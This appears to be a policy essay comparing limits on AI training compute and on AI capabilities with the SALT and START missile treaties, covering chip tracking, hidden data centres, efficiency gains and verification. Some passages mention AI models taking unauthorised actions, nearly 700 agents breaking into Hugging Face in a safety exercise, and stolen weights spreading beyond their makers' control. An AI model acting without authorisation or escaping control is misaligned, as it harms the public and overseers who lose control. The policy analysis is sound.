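Developers must obtain chips before training a large model, so a government can act before any dangerous capability exists. Capability tests can be run only on a model that is at least partly trained. By then, a dangerous model may already be on a company's computers, where it could be stolen or act in ways its developers did not intend.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a limit on compute also restrains models whose most dangerous ability nobody has identified. Like testing, SALT II left a gap, because it did not limit missile accuracy.

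Chips are also easier to count than capabilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

Old chips are harder to find. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. They also report that satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The table shows how long 10,000 such chips would take to reach various limits, if each managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second,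 about 40 percent of its rated speed:

| Limit on training compute | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | 1 month |
| 10^26 operations | 9 to 10 months |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years |

A hidden centre of this size would be a poor way to evade a cap of 10^27, but it could break a cap of 10^24 in about three days. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to enforce. Current laws do not attempt this kind of checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they rely on developers' self-reported figures.

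The main weakness of a scale limit is that training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, and it has become less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably used less training compute. The initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, once used nearly all the compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that a later stage of training by trial and error and the computation a model uses when it runs now matter more than they did. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on part of the large model's ability with much less computation.

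Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. According to the table above, a data centre small enough for satellites to miss could then train a model with that capability in a month instead of most of a year. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer unusual, while some dangerous ones fall below it.

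The missile treaties suggest that a cap on scale could speed up gains in training efficiency. When SALT I froze the number of launchers, both countries put more warheads on each one. A cap on training compute would give developers a similar reason to get more capability out of each operation. More efficient methods are much harder to see than new silos, and once they spread, people with fewer chips can use them too. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to look for such methods, so the extra effect might be small. But a government that capped only compute would repeat the choice that the Scowcroft Commission blamed for the growth in warheads.

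### The case for limiting capabilities

A capability cap addresses the danger directly. It would cover a small model trained to design pathogens, which a limit on training compute would miss, and it would not restrict a huge model that was good at translation but harmless. It would also cover dangerous abilities that come from better tools or from more computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute rules and finds that none imposes any duty on inference, the stage at which people use a model.

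The best argument for such a cap is that developers would give up relatively little. SALT II let both countries keep and modernise most of their missiles. Similarly, a narrow ban on help with new biological weapons would let AI companies keep selling nearly everything they sell now. They might accept such a ban far more readily than a limit on the size of every model.

A developer may be unable to produce a useful capability without also producing a dangerous one. Training a model to write software very well gives it much of the skill needed to attack software, and training it in enough biology to design medicines may also give it knowledge of pathogens. Soviet engineers, by contrast, could stop at ten warheads on the SS-18 without making the rest of the missile worse. If general progress in AI also produces dangerous skills, a cap on those skills would limit general progress, and developers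 would resist it as hard as they would a limit on training scale.

Checking a capability cap would also require more access. Scharre and Lamberth quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the transparency that proves compliance with an arms control agreement can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. START I dealt with this by putting covers over the warheads. If an inspector tests whether a model can find secret flaws in software, and it can, the inspector learns some of those flaws. Compute may be easier to verify without exposing sensitive information. War on the Rocks describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how they were used without disclosing training details.

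Governments can make promises they have no way to check. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and calls this a fragile choice. The latest American-Chinese understanding on AI is one such promise. The American treasury secretary said Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements released after their talks did not include this.

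### Using both

SALT II and START II limited both the properties of missiles and the number of weapons. Each restricted the number of warheads per missile, but SALT II also limited launchers and START II also limited total warheads. Without these numerical limits, a country could have made up for having fewer warheads on each missile by building more missiles.

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of AI limit would be to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what their developers may do. *Beyond Training* supports the first half, calling compute thresholds useful for screening models but inadequate for governing what happens after training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes making the compute limit the main rule and using capability tests to decide when to lower it. Baker imagines an agreement under which an independent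 safety auditor would have to approve any training run above a high compute threshold before it starts.

A START I rule is a closer precedent for this than either property limit. It gave a new missile a minimum warhead number based on its throw-weight, even if the missile had carried fewer in tests. A similar AI rule would assume that any model above a certain amount of compute had a dangerous capability until its developer proved otherwise, so developers would gain nothing from weak testing. The EU's presumption of systemic risk already works somewhat like this, since a developer can try to rebut it, but a developer that fails faces duties rather than a ban.

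The missile treaties also suggest a numerical limit on how many copies of a model can run at once, which existing AI laws leave out. The total number of warheads equalled the number of missiles times the warheads on each. For AI, the number of missiles corresponds to the number of copies running, and the warheads on each missile correspond to what one copy can do. Training compute determines neither exactly. The number of copies depends on the chips available for inference.

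Many copies of an AI model can work together. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Capping what one copy can do without limiting the number of copies would be like a treaty that allowed any number of missiles with one warhead each. Such a treaty could still have been stabilising, because single-warhead missiles are poor targets, but more copies of an AI agent offer no similar benefit to the other side.

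A rule that combined a compute threshold with capability tests would have the enforcement problems of both. If efficiency gains let developers train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, nobody would be required to test it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rule and make hidden data centres harder to find.

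### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear missiles have almost no civilian use, so the United States gave up no commercial income when it reduced the Minuteman III to one warhead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI's combined military and economic value gives states far stronger reasons to build it than they had for earlier subjects of arms control. A government that capped a general-purpose AI model would be giving up income, scientific work and perhaps better defences, as well as a weapon.

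Governments also owned the missiles, so the leaders who signed SALT II could order the air force to obey it. The leading AI models are built by private companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in Arms Control Today, warns that these companies' laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. A government would have to control its own companies before it could promise anything to another government. This is possible. Baker notes that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already visit private nuclear plants. But those plants use a few well-understood processes, whereas an AI company may change its methods several times a year.

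An SS-18 with ten warheads was dangerous because a leader might decide to fire it, but AI can also cause harm that nobody ordered. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A treaty that balanced the capabilities of two rival states would do nothing about the danger of unauthorised actions, and might make it worse if it let each side keep a model it could not fully control.

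The deepest difference between missiles and AI models is that models can be copied. An SS-18 destroyed under START II could not have reappeared somewhere else. A model's weights are a computer file, and inspectors who watched a company delete it would have no way of knowing whether another copy existed. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) offers a comparison that fits copying better, because a stolen model, like an escaped pathogen, can multiply beyond its maker's control. The chips needed to run the copies cannot be duplicated in this way, so even after a model had spread, governments could still try to limit how many copies ran at once.
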